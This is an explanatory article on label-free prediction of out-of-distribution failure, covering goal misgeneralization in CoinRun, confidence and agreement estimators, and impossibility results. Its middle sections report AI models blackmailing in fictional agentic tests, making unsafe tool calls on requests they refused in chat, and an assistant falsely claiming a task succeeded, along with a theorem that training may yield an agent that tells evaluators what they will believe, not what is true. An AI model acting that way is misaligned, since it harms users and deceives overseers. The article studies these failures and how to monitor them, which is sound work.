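# Predicting out-of-distribution failure without labels from signals inside a model

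## What it means to predict failure without labels

Machine learning models learn from examples and work best on inputs that resemble those examples, but in use they also receive inputs that do not. A model that reads chest X-rays accurately at one hospital may misread them at another, and a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests in conversation may carry them out once it can operate software. Developers can measure such failures if they have the right answer, or label, for each new input. Often they do not, because labelling is expensive or the new inputs do not exist yet. Researchers have therefore looked for warning signs in the model itself, such as the confidence of its outputs or the geometry of its internal activations. How reliable these signs are depends on the kind of failure, and a simple video game illustrates the main distinction.

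### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. It learned by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour brings reward. In all 100,000 computer-generated training levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

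For this agent, levels with the coin at the right-hand end are in-distribution (ID), meaning they come from the same distribution as the training data. Levels with the coin elsewhere are out-of-distribution (OOD), and differ only in the coin's position. A label is the correct answer or intended behaviour for an input, supplied from outside the model. Here the label amounts to "get the coin, wherever it is". The reward provided that information during training, but it never distinguished getting the coin from reaching the end of the level, because the two always happened together.

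When the coin moved, the agent showed goal misgeneralization, which is competent behaviour in pursuit of something other than the intended goal. If it had got stuck or run into enemies, that would have been a capability failure, which is incompetent behaviour on new inputs. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the term for any learning system, with or without rewards. The model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would get it to do the task, and its actual behaviour must fit some other goal and not the intended one. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal explicitly or to want anything.

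The two failures call for different remedies. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider an agent that plans by predicting the consequences of its actions. Better predictions would make the agent less clumsy, but if its goal is wrong, they would also make it better at reaching that goal.

The CoinRun agent might have learned the goal "go right" or "go to the wall". To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. So the critic and the part that chose the actions had learned different substitutes for the coin. This is a problem for inferring a goal from a model's internals, since the critic's estimates would have pointed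 to a place where the agent did not stop.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test with two conditions. The first is that p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ), meaning that the agent's path through its environment, τ, is more probable for an agent pursuing some reward than for a "device", a fixed table of reactions to whatever is in front of it. The first probability is averaged over many possible rewards and the second over many possible tables. The second condition is that the agent earns little of the intended reward. They tried the test in a small grid world, on paths constructed to imitate each outcome. The probability that an agent had produced the path was 0.07 for the capability failure and 0.9999 for both the path to the wrong square and the path to the right one. The first condition, which needs no labels, therefore distinguishes competence from incompetence, but distinguishing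 a right goal from a wrong one requires the intended reward, which is a label.

When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often. They could make this change because they knew which feature to vary.

### When safety behaviour does not carry over

"Safety behaviour" here means conduct that developers try to instil in a language model, such as refusing harmful requests or reporting errors truthfully. It can also fail in new settings, and Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes one such failure. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, the vast majority of the alignment training consisted of ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using software tools to act on its own. In fictional test scenarios that did involve such tools, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in up to 96% of trials. Anthropic now thinks that the tendency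 came from the earlier stage of training on general text, and that the chat training failed to suppress it outside chat. Its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have never blackmailed anyone in this test.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured a similar gap in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They gave five openly available models the same harmful requests, first as plain chat and then with tools for tasks such as wiring money or retrieving patient records. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the ordinary tool setting. The worst of the five, Qwen3-14B, had refused three quarters of the harmful requests in chat. The two versions differed in wording as well as in the presence of tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

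It is debatable whether these cases count as goal misgeneralization. The models were clearly competent, but it is harder to identify another goal they pursued, and the training may never have extended to the new setting. A developer who wants a warning faces much the same difficulty either way, because the behaviour looks right on every input of the familiar kind.

### Why good test results do not settle the matter

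The usual check on a model is its accuracy on held-out ID data, which comes from the same distribution as the training data but was not used in training. In CoinRun, an agent that seeks coins and one that runs right would both get full marks on any number of new levels with the coin at the right. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity, where two goals produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. An earlier paper, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), describes a more general problem. Many predictors can do equally well on held-out ID data, so their accuracy on it gives no reason to prefer one over another. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026)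 found that image classifiers with nearly identical ID accuracy can still differ a great deal on other data.

ID accuracy can even rise while OOD accuracy collapses. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a small language model that does this. They put one of two tags, A or B, in front of each multiple-choice question and trained the model to imitate two characters. "Alice" answered A-tagged questions correctly and refused B-tagged ones, and "Bob" did the reverse. After this stage the model played each character about half the time. They then used reinforcement learning on A-tagged questions alone, rewarding correct answers but not the use of either name. The model came to behave like Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A-tagged questions and fell from 40% to zero on B-tagged ones, although the questions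 behind the tags were the same. The set-up is artificial, as its designers admit, but a developer who tested only on A-tagged questions would have seen only the improvement.

Adding the known failure to the training set does not solve this problem. When Anthropic trained on scenarios very like its blackmail test, the test became in-distribution. The blackmail rate fell significantly, but results on a broader held-out assessment did not improve.

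### What a signal needs

A label-free signal is any quantity that one can compute without labels on the OOD inputs. Most such signals still use labels on the training data at some point. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts evaluation methods by whether the available test data is labelled, unlabelled or absent. For signals, it also helps to ask whether the method needs other models or a record of earlier failures, which gives four groups.

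Source-only signals need just the trained model and ID data. Examples are the flatness of the training loss and the geometry of the model's representations (the vectors of activations it produces for each input). In *STAMP*, Mahbub and Biswas (2026) propose one computed only from the model's outputs. They give a classifier pairs of images that should produce similar outputs, such as successive X-rays of one patient, and pairs of unrelated images. The score is 1 − SV/AV, where SV is the average squared difference between the outputs for related pairs and AV is the same average for unrelated pairs. A score near 1 means that the outputs vary with the patient and hardly at all with incidental features of the image. Across 44 chest X-ray models, ranking by this score closely matched ranking by performance on three outside collections of X-rays, with rank correlations of about 0.85, where 1 is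 perfect. On a fourth, used to test only for pneumonia, the correlation was 0.31.

Those figures are less impressive when compared with a simple baseline. Mahbub and Biswas also tested how well the models' in-distribution (ID) accuracy, measured on the original labelled source data, predicted their out-of-distribution performance. On the same three collections, ID accuracy did about as well as their score, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.83 against 0.71 to 0.76 on the same scale. ID accuracy does not fully determine out-of-distribution performance, but it is often informative, so a new signal is useful only for what it adds. Their score did add some information, since it correlated moderately (0.41 to 0.51) with how far each model departed from the general trend.

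A second group needs unlabelled OOD inputs as well. The simplest is average confidence, the mean probability that a classifier assigns to its top answer on the new inputs. Measures of how novel an input looks also belong here, because they are computed on those inputs. A third group needs several models and measures their agreement, which is how often they give the same output on the same unlabelled inputs.

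The fourth group needs either calibration runs, which are earlier training runs with known outcomes, or labelled examples of some concept. Nghiem and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used calibration runs to build a monitor for models that turn harmful during further training. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), they built it on four kinds of training data and tested it on three others. Gupta and colleagues used labelled examples. They took a model's average activations on harmful chat prompts and subtracted its average on benign ones, which gave a direction in the space of activations. Although the labels came from chat, the direction helped predict unsafe tool calls, which were more likely in all five models when a request with tools attached had a low value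 along it.

Of these four groups, only source-only signals can give a warning before anyone has seen either a deployment input or an earlier failure. Confidence and agreement can't be computed without new inputs. A calibrated monitor can produce a reading before release, but only if someone has already seen other runs fail or written examples of what to look for. It may miss a kind of failure that nobody thought of.

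Although a source-only signal gives an early warning, it cannot respond to the shift. It would give the CoinRun agent the same number whether the coin is about to move or the enemies are about to change. Since no method works for every shift, the number is useful only under some assumption about which shifts will come. Mahbub and Biswas explicitly assume that the right answer for a given image stays the same and that the new images are not too far from the old ones, but the ID data cannot confirm either assumption.

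### Three tasks, and how to score them

Papers often claim to "predict OOD performance", which can mean any of three tasks. The first is ranking several models to pick the one likely to do best. The second is estimating a single model's failure rate on a new dataset to decide whether it is good enough to use. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these two tasks. The third is flagging individual inputs while the model is running. In an example from *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), an assistant tells the user it has added an item to a to-do list when the software had returned an error. A developer wants to catch that particular conversation, and an accurate estimate of how often such failures happen would not help.

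The following invented numbers show how researchers score each task. The first four rows concern whole models, and the last two concern inputs to a single model.

| Case | Signal | Truth, which labels would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | estimated OOD accuracy 85% | 70% |
| Model B | estimated OOD accuracy 80% | 60% |
| Model C | estimated OOD accuracy 75% | 65% |
| Model D | estimated OOD accuracy 65% | 50% |
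| Three inputs | alarm scores 9, 6 and 2 | failures |
| Five inputs | alarm scores 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 | harmless |

The usual measure for ranking is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings and ignores the sizes of the numbers. It is 1 for identical orderings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. If there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here the signal ranks B above C although C is better, and it ranks the other models correctly, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 0.8.

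The natural measure for estimating a failure rate is the mean absolute error, the average gap between estimate and truth. The gaps are 15, 20, 10 and 15 percentage points, so the error is 15 points. The signal ranks the models rather well but overestimates the accuracy of every one. Subtracting 15 points from each estimate would cut the error to 2.5 points, but nobody could know to do this without some labels from the new data. Any result reported only as a correlation calls for the same caution, because a signal can track accuracy closely without giving a usable percentage. Deng and colleagues, for instance, score even their accuracy-estimation task by how closely a signal tracks accuracy across test sets.

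Flagging needs other measures, such as AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Three failures and five harmless inputs make 15 pairs. The failure with score 9 ranks above all five harmless inputs, the one with score 6 ranks above four, and the one with score 2 ranks above one. The failure ranks higher in 10 of the 15 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67.

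AUROC averages over every possible alarm threshold, including many that would be useless in practice. Recall at a fixed false positive rate describes one threshold that a developer might use. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases flagged, and recall is the share of real failures flagged. If the developer tolerates one false alarm among the five harmless inputs, a rate of 20%, the threshold can sit just above 5 and catch the failures with scores of 9 and 6, for a recall of 67%. If the developer tolerates none, the threshold has to go up to 7 and recall drops to 33%.

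Real monitors have to work near that strict end. Feng and colleagues allow a false positive rate of 1% and set the threshold on harmless ID conversations. Even at that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false alarms, regardless of how many real failures there are. The 1% holds only for harmless conversations like those used to set the threshold, and unfamiliar kinds may set off the alarm far more often.

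## Estimating accuracy from confidence, and why no method works for every shift

The simplest way to estimate a classifier's accuracy from its own probabilities is to average its confidence, but this estimate is usually too high because neural networks tend to be overconfident. A correction fitted to ID data often stops working on new data. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses the same probabilities differently and has become a standard baseline. They also proved that no label-free method, including ATC, can work for every shift.

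### How the threshold works

The developer first measures the model's error on labelled ID data that it did not train on. The next step is to find the threshold *t* for which the share of those inputs with confidence below *t* equals the error. The predicted OOD error is then the share of unlabelled OOD inputs with confidence below the same *t*. Here are ten invented scores of each kind:

| Inputs | Confidence in the top answer |
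|---|---|
| ID, labelled | 0.99, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.83, 0.76, 0.64, 0.52 |
| OOD, unlabelled | 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.77, 0.63, 0.60, 0.55, 0.47 |

Suppose the model was wrong on the ID inputs with scores 0.83 and 0.52. Its ID error is 20%, so two of the ten ID scores must fall below the threshold, which we can set at 0.70. Four of the OOD scores fall below 0.70, so ATC predicts an error of 40%. The average confidence on the OOD inputs is 0.75, which would suggest an error of only 25%.

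The threshold does not separate right answers from wrong ones. One wrong answer (0.83) lies above it and one right answer (0.64) lies below it, but these cancel, so the number of answers above the threshold still equals the number of right answers. ATC is accurate on new data if such cases still cancel there, and we cannot tell from the unlabelled scores whether they do.

Maaz, Qiao and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* that the estimate depends only on how the scores order the inputs, so the probabilities need not be accurate. Inflating all of a model's confidences in the same way would shift the threshold too and leave the estimate unchanged.

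### How accurate the estimates are

Garg and colleagues tested ATC on image and text classifiers. The table gives the mean absolute error, in percentage points, of three estimators after a standard recalibration on ID data. "Disagreement" means the share of inputs on which two separately trained copies of a model differ.

| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs with added blur, noise and so on | 8.5 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
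| ImageNet, natural shifts such as newly collected photographs | 6.0 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Satellite images from other years and regions | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews by other customers | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living-17, familiar subtypes of each class | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| Living-17, new subtypes of each class | 26.1 | 23.5 | 14.5 |

ATC has the smallest error in every row, but the last row, Living-17, shows its main weakness. There, a classifier sorts pictures of living things into broad classes, and the new test images show subtypes that were absent from training, as if it had learned "dog" from some breeds and was then tested on others. ATC's estimates miss by 14.5 points on average, which is too much for most decisions about whether to use a model.

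A broader comparison, *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), found worse failures. It tested ATC and nine other estimators on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models, and scored each method on how well it ranked the models by accuracy rather than on how close its accuracy estimates were. ATC's rank correlation with true accuracy was 0.95 on artificially corrupted versions of the small photographs in CIFAR-10. It was 0.22 on Waterbirds, where the test images show waterbirds against the land backgrounds that usually appear with landbirds in training, and 0.05 on chest X-rays of ill women from CheXpert.

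Yu and colleagues blame shortcuts that make models overconfident. If most blond people in the training photographs are women, a model may confidently classify blond men as not blond. ATC counts those errors as correct because their confidence is above its threshold. One of their checks supports this explanation. When they divided another image collection by category, which creates subgroups without a strong shortcut, ATC's correlations were between 0.74 and 0.88.

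ATC can still work when a classifier relies on a shortcut. Garg and colleagues proved that, in an artificial two-class problem with one fully reliable feature and one shortcut, ATC estimates accuracy correctly given enough data, however often the shortcut misleads the classifier in the new data. All the errors and all the scores below the threshold come from inputs on which the shortcut misleads, so the error rate and the share of scores below the threshold rise and fall together. The proof requires the reliable feature to keep its old distribution within each class. If that feature's range shrinks, ATC can overestimate accuracy. The Waterbirds result suggests that real networks do not behave so regularly.

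Other methods fail on other shifts. Confidence optimal transport compares the mix of labels a model predicts on new data with the mix of true labels in the ID data, and treats a large distance as a sign of error. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, it ranked models almost perfectly on corrupted CIFAR-10 images (0.98) but in nearly reverse order on Waterbirds (−0.96). The order probably reversed because the Waterbirds test group contains only waterbirds, so the more of them a model gets right, the further its predicted mix is from the ID mix.

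### Newer estimators

Later work has mostly refined the threshold or added other information. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) give each predicted class its own threshold, because models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Across three image-classification tasks and 197 shifts, this cut ATC's mean error from 4.4 to 3.5 points, and to 2.9 when they also recalibrated the confidences. Averaged over several estimators, class-specific corrections cut the error from 6.6 to 5.8 points across all the shifts, and from 27.0 to 21.7 points when the new data contained only the two rarest classes.

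*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) describes an estimator that uses the mix of labels in the training data as its reference. It was more reliable than average confidence as the detectors' predictions shifted, with most errors below 10 points. The Waterbirds reversal suggests that such a reference is risky where the true mix of classes may change. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that a model's own outputs become biased under shift, and so takes evidence from a separate, general-purpose model.

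For language models, researchers often want to know which answers to accept without human review. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), the answers accepted by a trained confidence score with a fixed cut-off were 95% correct on familiar datasets and 88% correct on six unfamiliar ones. Part of this drop occurred because the model's overall accuracy fell from 81% to 65%. A stricter cut-off restored 95% accuracy on the unfamiliar datasets, but it accepted only 21% of the answers, and finding it required labels from those datasets. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) explains that trained scores can be fragile because they learn which kinds of question are easy, and that knowledge does not transfer. The average log-probability of the words the model produced needed no such training and stayed much more reliable on unfamiliar data.

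### The impossibility argument

No refinement of this kind can produce a method that works for every shift. The argument has four steps:

1. A label-free method has only the model, the labelled ID data and the unlabelled OOD inputs to work with.
2. Two labelling rules can agree on all the ID data and still give different labels to some OOD inputs.
3. The model, the ID data and the OOD inputs are the same under both rules, so the method must return the same estimate under both.
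4. Some models have different accuracies under the two rules, and for such a model the estimate is wrong under at least one of them.

Suppose there are two possible labels, and the two rules disagree on all ten OOD inputs scored above. If the model is wrong on four of them under one rule, it is wrong on the other six under the other rule. ATC predicts an error of 40% in both cases because the scores are the same.

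Let *p*ₛ(*x*, *y*) be the distribution of ID inputs and labels, *p*ₜ(*x*) the distribution of OOD inputs, and *p*ₜ(*y*|*x*) the probability of each label given an OOD input. Garg and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, one can determine the OOD accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if *p*ₛ(*x*, *y*) and *p*ₜ(*x*) leave just one possibility for *p*ₜ(*y*|*x*). To prove the "only if" part, they take two possibilities and construct a classifier that, wherever the two differ, predicts a label that is more probable under the first. Its error is therefore higher under the second. The result is limited to arbitrary classifiers because, for a particular classifier, the differences might cancel and leave its accuracy the same under both possibilities.

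The ambiguity can arise even between two ordinary shifts. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 50 are ill, and a shadow appears on the X-rays of 45 of the ill patients and 15 of the healthy ones. A classifier that calls every shadow an illness makes 20 errors. At a new hospital, only 36 of 100 patients have a shadow, and nobody knows who is ill. Two explanations fit these X-rays equally well. Under covariate shift, inputs change in frequency but the probability of illness given each input stays the same. A quarter of the patients with a shadow would then be healthy and an eighth of those without one would be ill, making 9 + 8 = 17 errors. Under label shift, the illness has become rarer, but shadows are as common as before among the ill and among the healthy. In that case 10 patients are ill, and the classifier misses 1 of them and wrongly flags 27 healthy people, making 28 errors.

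Collecting more X-rays would not help. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, for classifiers that return a list of plausible labels instead of a single one. If two possibilities cannot be distinguished without labels, a method that has to be reliable for every class under both must return needlessly long lists under one of them, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

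### From labels to intended goals

The same reasoning appears to apply to goals, although this is an inference, since Garg and colleagues wrote about classifiers and did not discuss agents. Suppose two developers both train on CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end. One wants an agent that reaches the coin, and the other wants an agent that reaches the end of the level. Both goals earn the same rewards on every training level, so if the developers use the same code and random seed, they get identical agents. If the coin is then moved and the agent runs past it to the end of the level, it fails at the first developer's goal but achieves the second's. Its confidence, the sharpness of its loss, its activations and any other quantity computed from the agent, its training data and the new levels would be the same whichever goal the developer intended.

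A researcher could still study the agent's activations and might discover that it learned to head for the wall. But to call that a failure, someone has to supply the label "get the coin", although that one label covers a great many levels.

A correct reward function does not remove the problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the CoinRun reward was correct, but running that reward on the new levels would amount to labelling them. Even if a developer assumes covariate shift, meaning that the right behaviour for a given input never changes, old labels can be reused only if the new inputs could also have occurred in training. No training level had a coin in the middle.

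*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a related result about training. It assumes goal-environment ambiguity, meaning that the same behaviour is optimal for the intended goal and a substitute goal on every training distribution. Suppose also that on some other distribution, anything optimal for the substitute does very badly by the intended goal. Then a training method that may return any agent that is optimal in training may return one that pursues the substitute. This is because an agent that is optimal for the substitute everywhere is also optimal for the intended goal throughout training, so nothing in training rules it out.

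The paper's main theorem applies this to honesty. Suppose the evaluator that rewards an AI's answers makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. In training, the AI then earns the same reward for saying what is true as for saying what the evaluator will believe. A training method that does not favor some optimal agents over others may therefore produce an agent that predicts what the evaluator will believe instead of an honest one.

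The theorem allows this outcome but does not establish how likely it is, and real training methods may favour some solutions over others. The theorem also covers only training that depends on behaviour, so feedback based on an agent's internals might avoid this outcome. The argument from the two CoinRun developers extends to internals, but it concerns only whether a measurement can reveal the intended goal, not which goal an agent is likely to learn.

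### Labels for a few inputs, or assumptions about the shift

A signal can still be useful if it shows that training was consistent with more than one goal, or identifies inputs on which those goals call for different behavior. A person can then label those inputs, as when an ensemble of agents asks for help because its members disagree. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls such cases "distinguishing levels". Its approach does not require developers to know these levels in advance, but they must be able to train on them with a reliable reward. If developers cannot train on any such level before deployment, they need some other assumption.

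Labeling even a small random sample can give a useful estimate of accuracy. For a classifier that is right about 60% of the time, labeling 100 randomly chosen examples gives an estimate with a standard error of about 5 points, well below ATC's average miss on the new Living-17 subtypes. More detailed guarantees require more labels. Han and colleagues show that setting a reliable threshold for each of *K* classes to within a tolerance ε can take a number of labels per class proportional to (log *K*)/ε², so halving the tolerance quadruples the number. Labels also help only if they are correct. When an evaluator cannot spot subtle bugs in a program, that evaluator's labels on the difficult cases will not distinguish an honest AI from one that predicts what the evaluator will say.

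A developer can instead assume something about the shift. They can reweight each labelled ID example by how much more or less common its input has become under covariate shift, or its class under label shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that performance estimators commonly assume that the relation between inputs and labels doesn't change. A developer can also assume that models' agreement with one another tracks their accuracy.

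Assumptions about how models learn can also help predict a model's goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a given shape and colour in a maze, then tested them in mazes with two objects. Across 108 agents, choices were consistent enough that a single score per object for each agent correctly predicted, in about 90% of held-out pairs, which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from a first stage of training often survived a second stage with a different target. Brown and Young used these patterns to build a simple simulation of how preferences form, which predicts an agent's choices from its training history. It also worked for types of training history not used to fit it. However, fitting it required the recorded choices of many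 earlier agents, and a developer would still have to say which choices were intended.

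## Agreement between image classifiers

The simplest way to use agreement is to estimate two classifiers' error as the rate at which they disagree. This misses errors when both give the same wrong answer, and in tests by Garg and colleagues the estimate was off by 6 to 24 points. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a better method, which measures how far agreement drops from ID to OOD data and assumes that accuracy drops in the same way. The method builds on an earlier finding about accuracy.

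### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. When they plotted each model's accuracy on ID test data against its accuracy on OOD data, the points for many shifts fell almost exactly on a straight line. R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that a linear fit to ID accuracy explains, was 0.996 for ImageNet models tested on newly collected photographs (ImageNetV2) and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Training a model for longer, or on anything from 1% to 80% of the data, only moved it along the line.

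The line becomes straight only on a suitable scale. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a gain of four points means more at 95% than at 55%. Miller and colleagues therefore use the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, which stretches the scale near its ends. Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this, so an accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. On this scale the relation is

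Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = *a* · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + *b*,

where *a* is the slope and *b* the bias. OOD accuracy is usually well below ID accuracy, but by an amount that the line predicts.

A simple model shows how such a line could arise. Suppose the inputs of two classes form round Gaussian clouds with spread σ, centred at *μ* and −*μ*. For a linear classifier with weights *θ*, the probit of its accuracy is *θ*ᵀ*μ*/(σ‖*θ*‖), which is the distance from a cloud's centre to the decision boundary in units of σ. Suppose a shift then changes *μ* to α*μ* + β*Δ*, where *Δ* is a random direction, and changes σ to γσ. The new probit is α/γ times the old one, plus a term proportional to *θ*ᵀ*Δ*. In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given *θ*, so this term is close to zero, and all the classifiers lie close to one line with slope α/γ.

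The argument holds only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the models learned. Miller and colleagues point out that an adversary who knew the models could choose a direction that breaks the line. A change in the shape of the clouds can also break it. Adding equal noise in every direction to the CIFAR-10 photographs lowered R² to 0.44, but noise with the same covariance as the photographs gave an R² of 0.93.

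On some real shifts, ID and OOD accuracy do not follow a line. In Camelyon17, classifiers look for tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that contributed no training data. Models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% accuracy on the new hospital's slides, so a developer who knew only a model's ID accuracy could not tell whether it was accurate there or no better than guessing. Agreement between classifiers offers a way to check whether the line holds without the OOD labels that this would seem to require.

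### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Baek and colleagues took the models that Miller and colleagues had trained, at least 150 for each of seven shifts, and added 50 ready-made ImageNet models for ImageNetV2. They found that where accuracy falls on a line, the agreement between pairs of neural networks does too, with nearly the same slope and bias. Where accuracy does not fall on a line, neither does agreement. The agreeing networks can have different architectures. The simpler version of their method, ALine-S, has four steps:

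1. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled ID data.
2. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on the ID inputs, and how often on the unlabelled OOD inputs.
3. Apply the probit transform to these agreement rates and fit a straight line to them, which gives *a* and *b*.
4. Put each model's ID accuracy into the same line to estimate its OOD accuracy.

For CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog, the agreement line has slope 0.870 and bias −0.239. The probit of 95% is 1.645, so for a model with 95% ID accuracy, the line gives 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.192, or a predicted OOD accuracy of about 88%. The line fitted to the true accuracies has slope 0.834 and bias −0.228 and gives about 87%.

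The pairwise version, ALine-D, also uses the OOD agreement of the particular models in question. For models *h* and *h*′, it estimates the average of their two OOD probit accuracies as

Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) + *a* · [average ID probit accuracy − Φ⁻¹(ID agreement)].

The term in brackets measures how far the pair's accuracy exceeds its agreement on ID data, and *a* converts this gap to the OOD scale. Suppose models A and B have ID accuracies of 95% and 90%, and agree on 92% of ID inputs and 84% of OOD inputs. With the slope for fog, the formula gives 0.994 + 0.870 × (1.463 − 1.405) = 1.05.

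One pair of models gives one equation with two unknowns, but three models form three pairs, which give three equations with three unknowns. If the average is 1.05 for A and B, 1.00 for A and C, and 0.90 for B and C, then A's value is 1.05 + 1.00 − 0.90 = 1.15, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 87%. The same calculation gives about 83% for B and 80% for C. With more than three models, there are more equations than unknowns, and ALine-D finds the values that fit them best.

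The table gives the slopes and R² of both lines, and the mean absolute error of ALine-D and ATC in percentage points.

| New data | Accuracy: slope (R²) | Agreement: slope (R²) | ALine-D error | ATC error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, newly collected photographs | 0.842 (0.999) | 0.857 (0.997) | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| CIFAR-10.2, another new collection | 0.768 (0.999) | 0.839 (0.996) | 3.93 | 4.35 |
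| ImageNetV2 | 0.946 (0.997) | 0.972 (0.993) | 2.06 | 1.14 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834 (0.995) | 0.870 (0.996) | 1.45 | 1.78 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.762 (0.974) | 0.766 (0.974) | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Satellite images | 0.952 (0.998) | 0.954 (0.995) | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.373 (0.263) | 0.381 (0.226) | 5.47 | 11.93 |
| iWildCam, wildlife cameras in new places | 0.700 (0.738) | 0.411 (0.424) | 4.95 | 12.12 |

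Baek and colleagues describe the error as at most 2 points where the line holds. This is true for most of these shifts and nearly true for ImageNetV2, but the error is clearly larger on CIFAR-10.2. ATC is about as accurate overall on the first six shifts, although it tends to misjudge models with low OOD accuracy. On the last two shifts, ALine-D has an error of about 5 points and ATC about 12. Average confidence did slightly better than ALine-D on iWildCam, with an error of 4.46 points.

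The method generally needed fewer than 15 models on the three shifts where Baek and colleagues varied the number. Even when the models were saved copies of one network from different stages of its training, the method's estimates were off by 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

Results on natural shifts are still a reason for caution. The benchmark by Yu and colleagues included an agreement-based estimator, and most of the methods in the benchmark generally failed on these shifts.

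### What the built-in check can miss

Unlike ATC, agreement gives the developer a check to run before trusting the estimate. If the agreement rates do not fall on a line, the accuracies probably don't either. A developer would have had this warning on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, where the R² for agreement was low.

A straight agreement line is less conclusive, because its slope can differ from that of the accuracy line. On CIFAR-10.2 both lines are almost perfectly straight, but for a model with 95% ID accuracy, the agreement line gives an OOD accuracy of 88% and the accuracy line gives 84%. This four-point difference is about the size of the error in the table. The developer sees only the agreement line and so has no reason to suspect the error. The mismatch is more common for other kinds of classifier, such as random forests. Their agreement can also fall on a line, but Baek and colleagues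 found that its slope and bias generally match those of the accuracy line only for neural networks, and they do not know why.

No such check could be complete, because the impossibility result also covers agreement. For example, if two models on a two-class task err independently and are each right with probability *p*, they agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This is 58% whether *p* is 0.7 or 0.3.

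### Fine-tuned foundation models

Baek and colleagues mostly studied networks trained at length on the task. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large model already trained on very broad data, and train it a little further. Models made this way from the same foundation model may still share most of their mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) investigates whether the method still works for such models.

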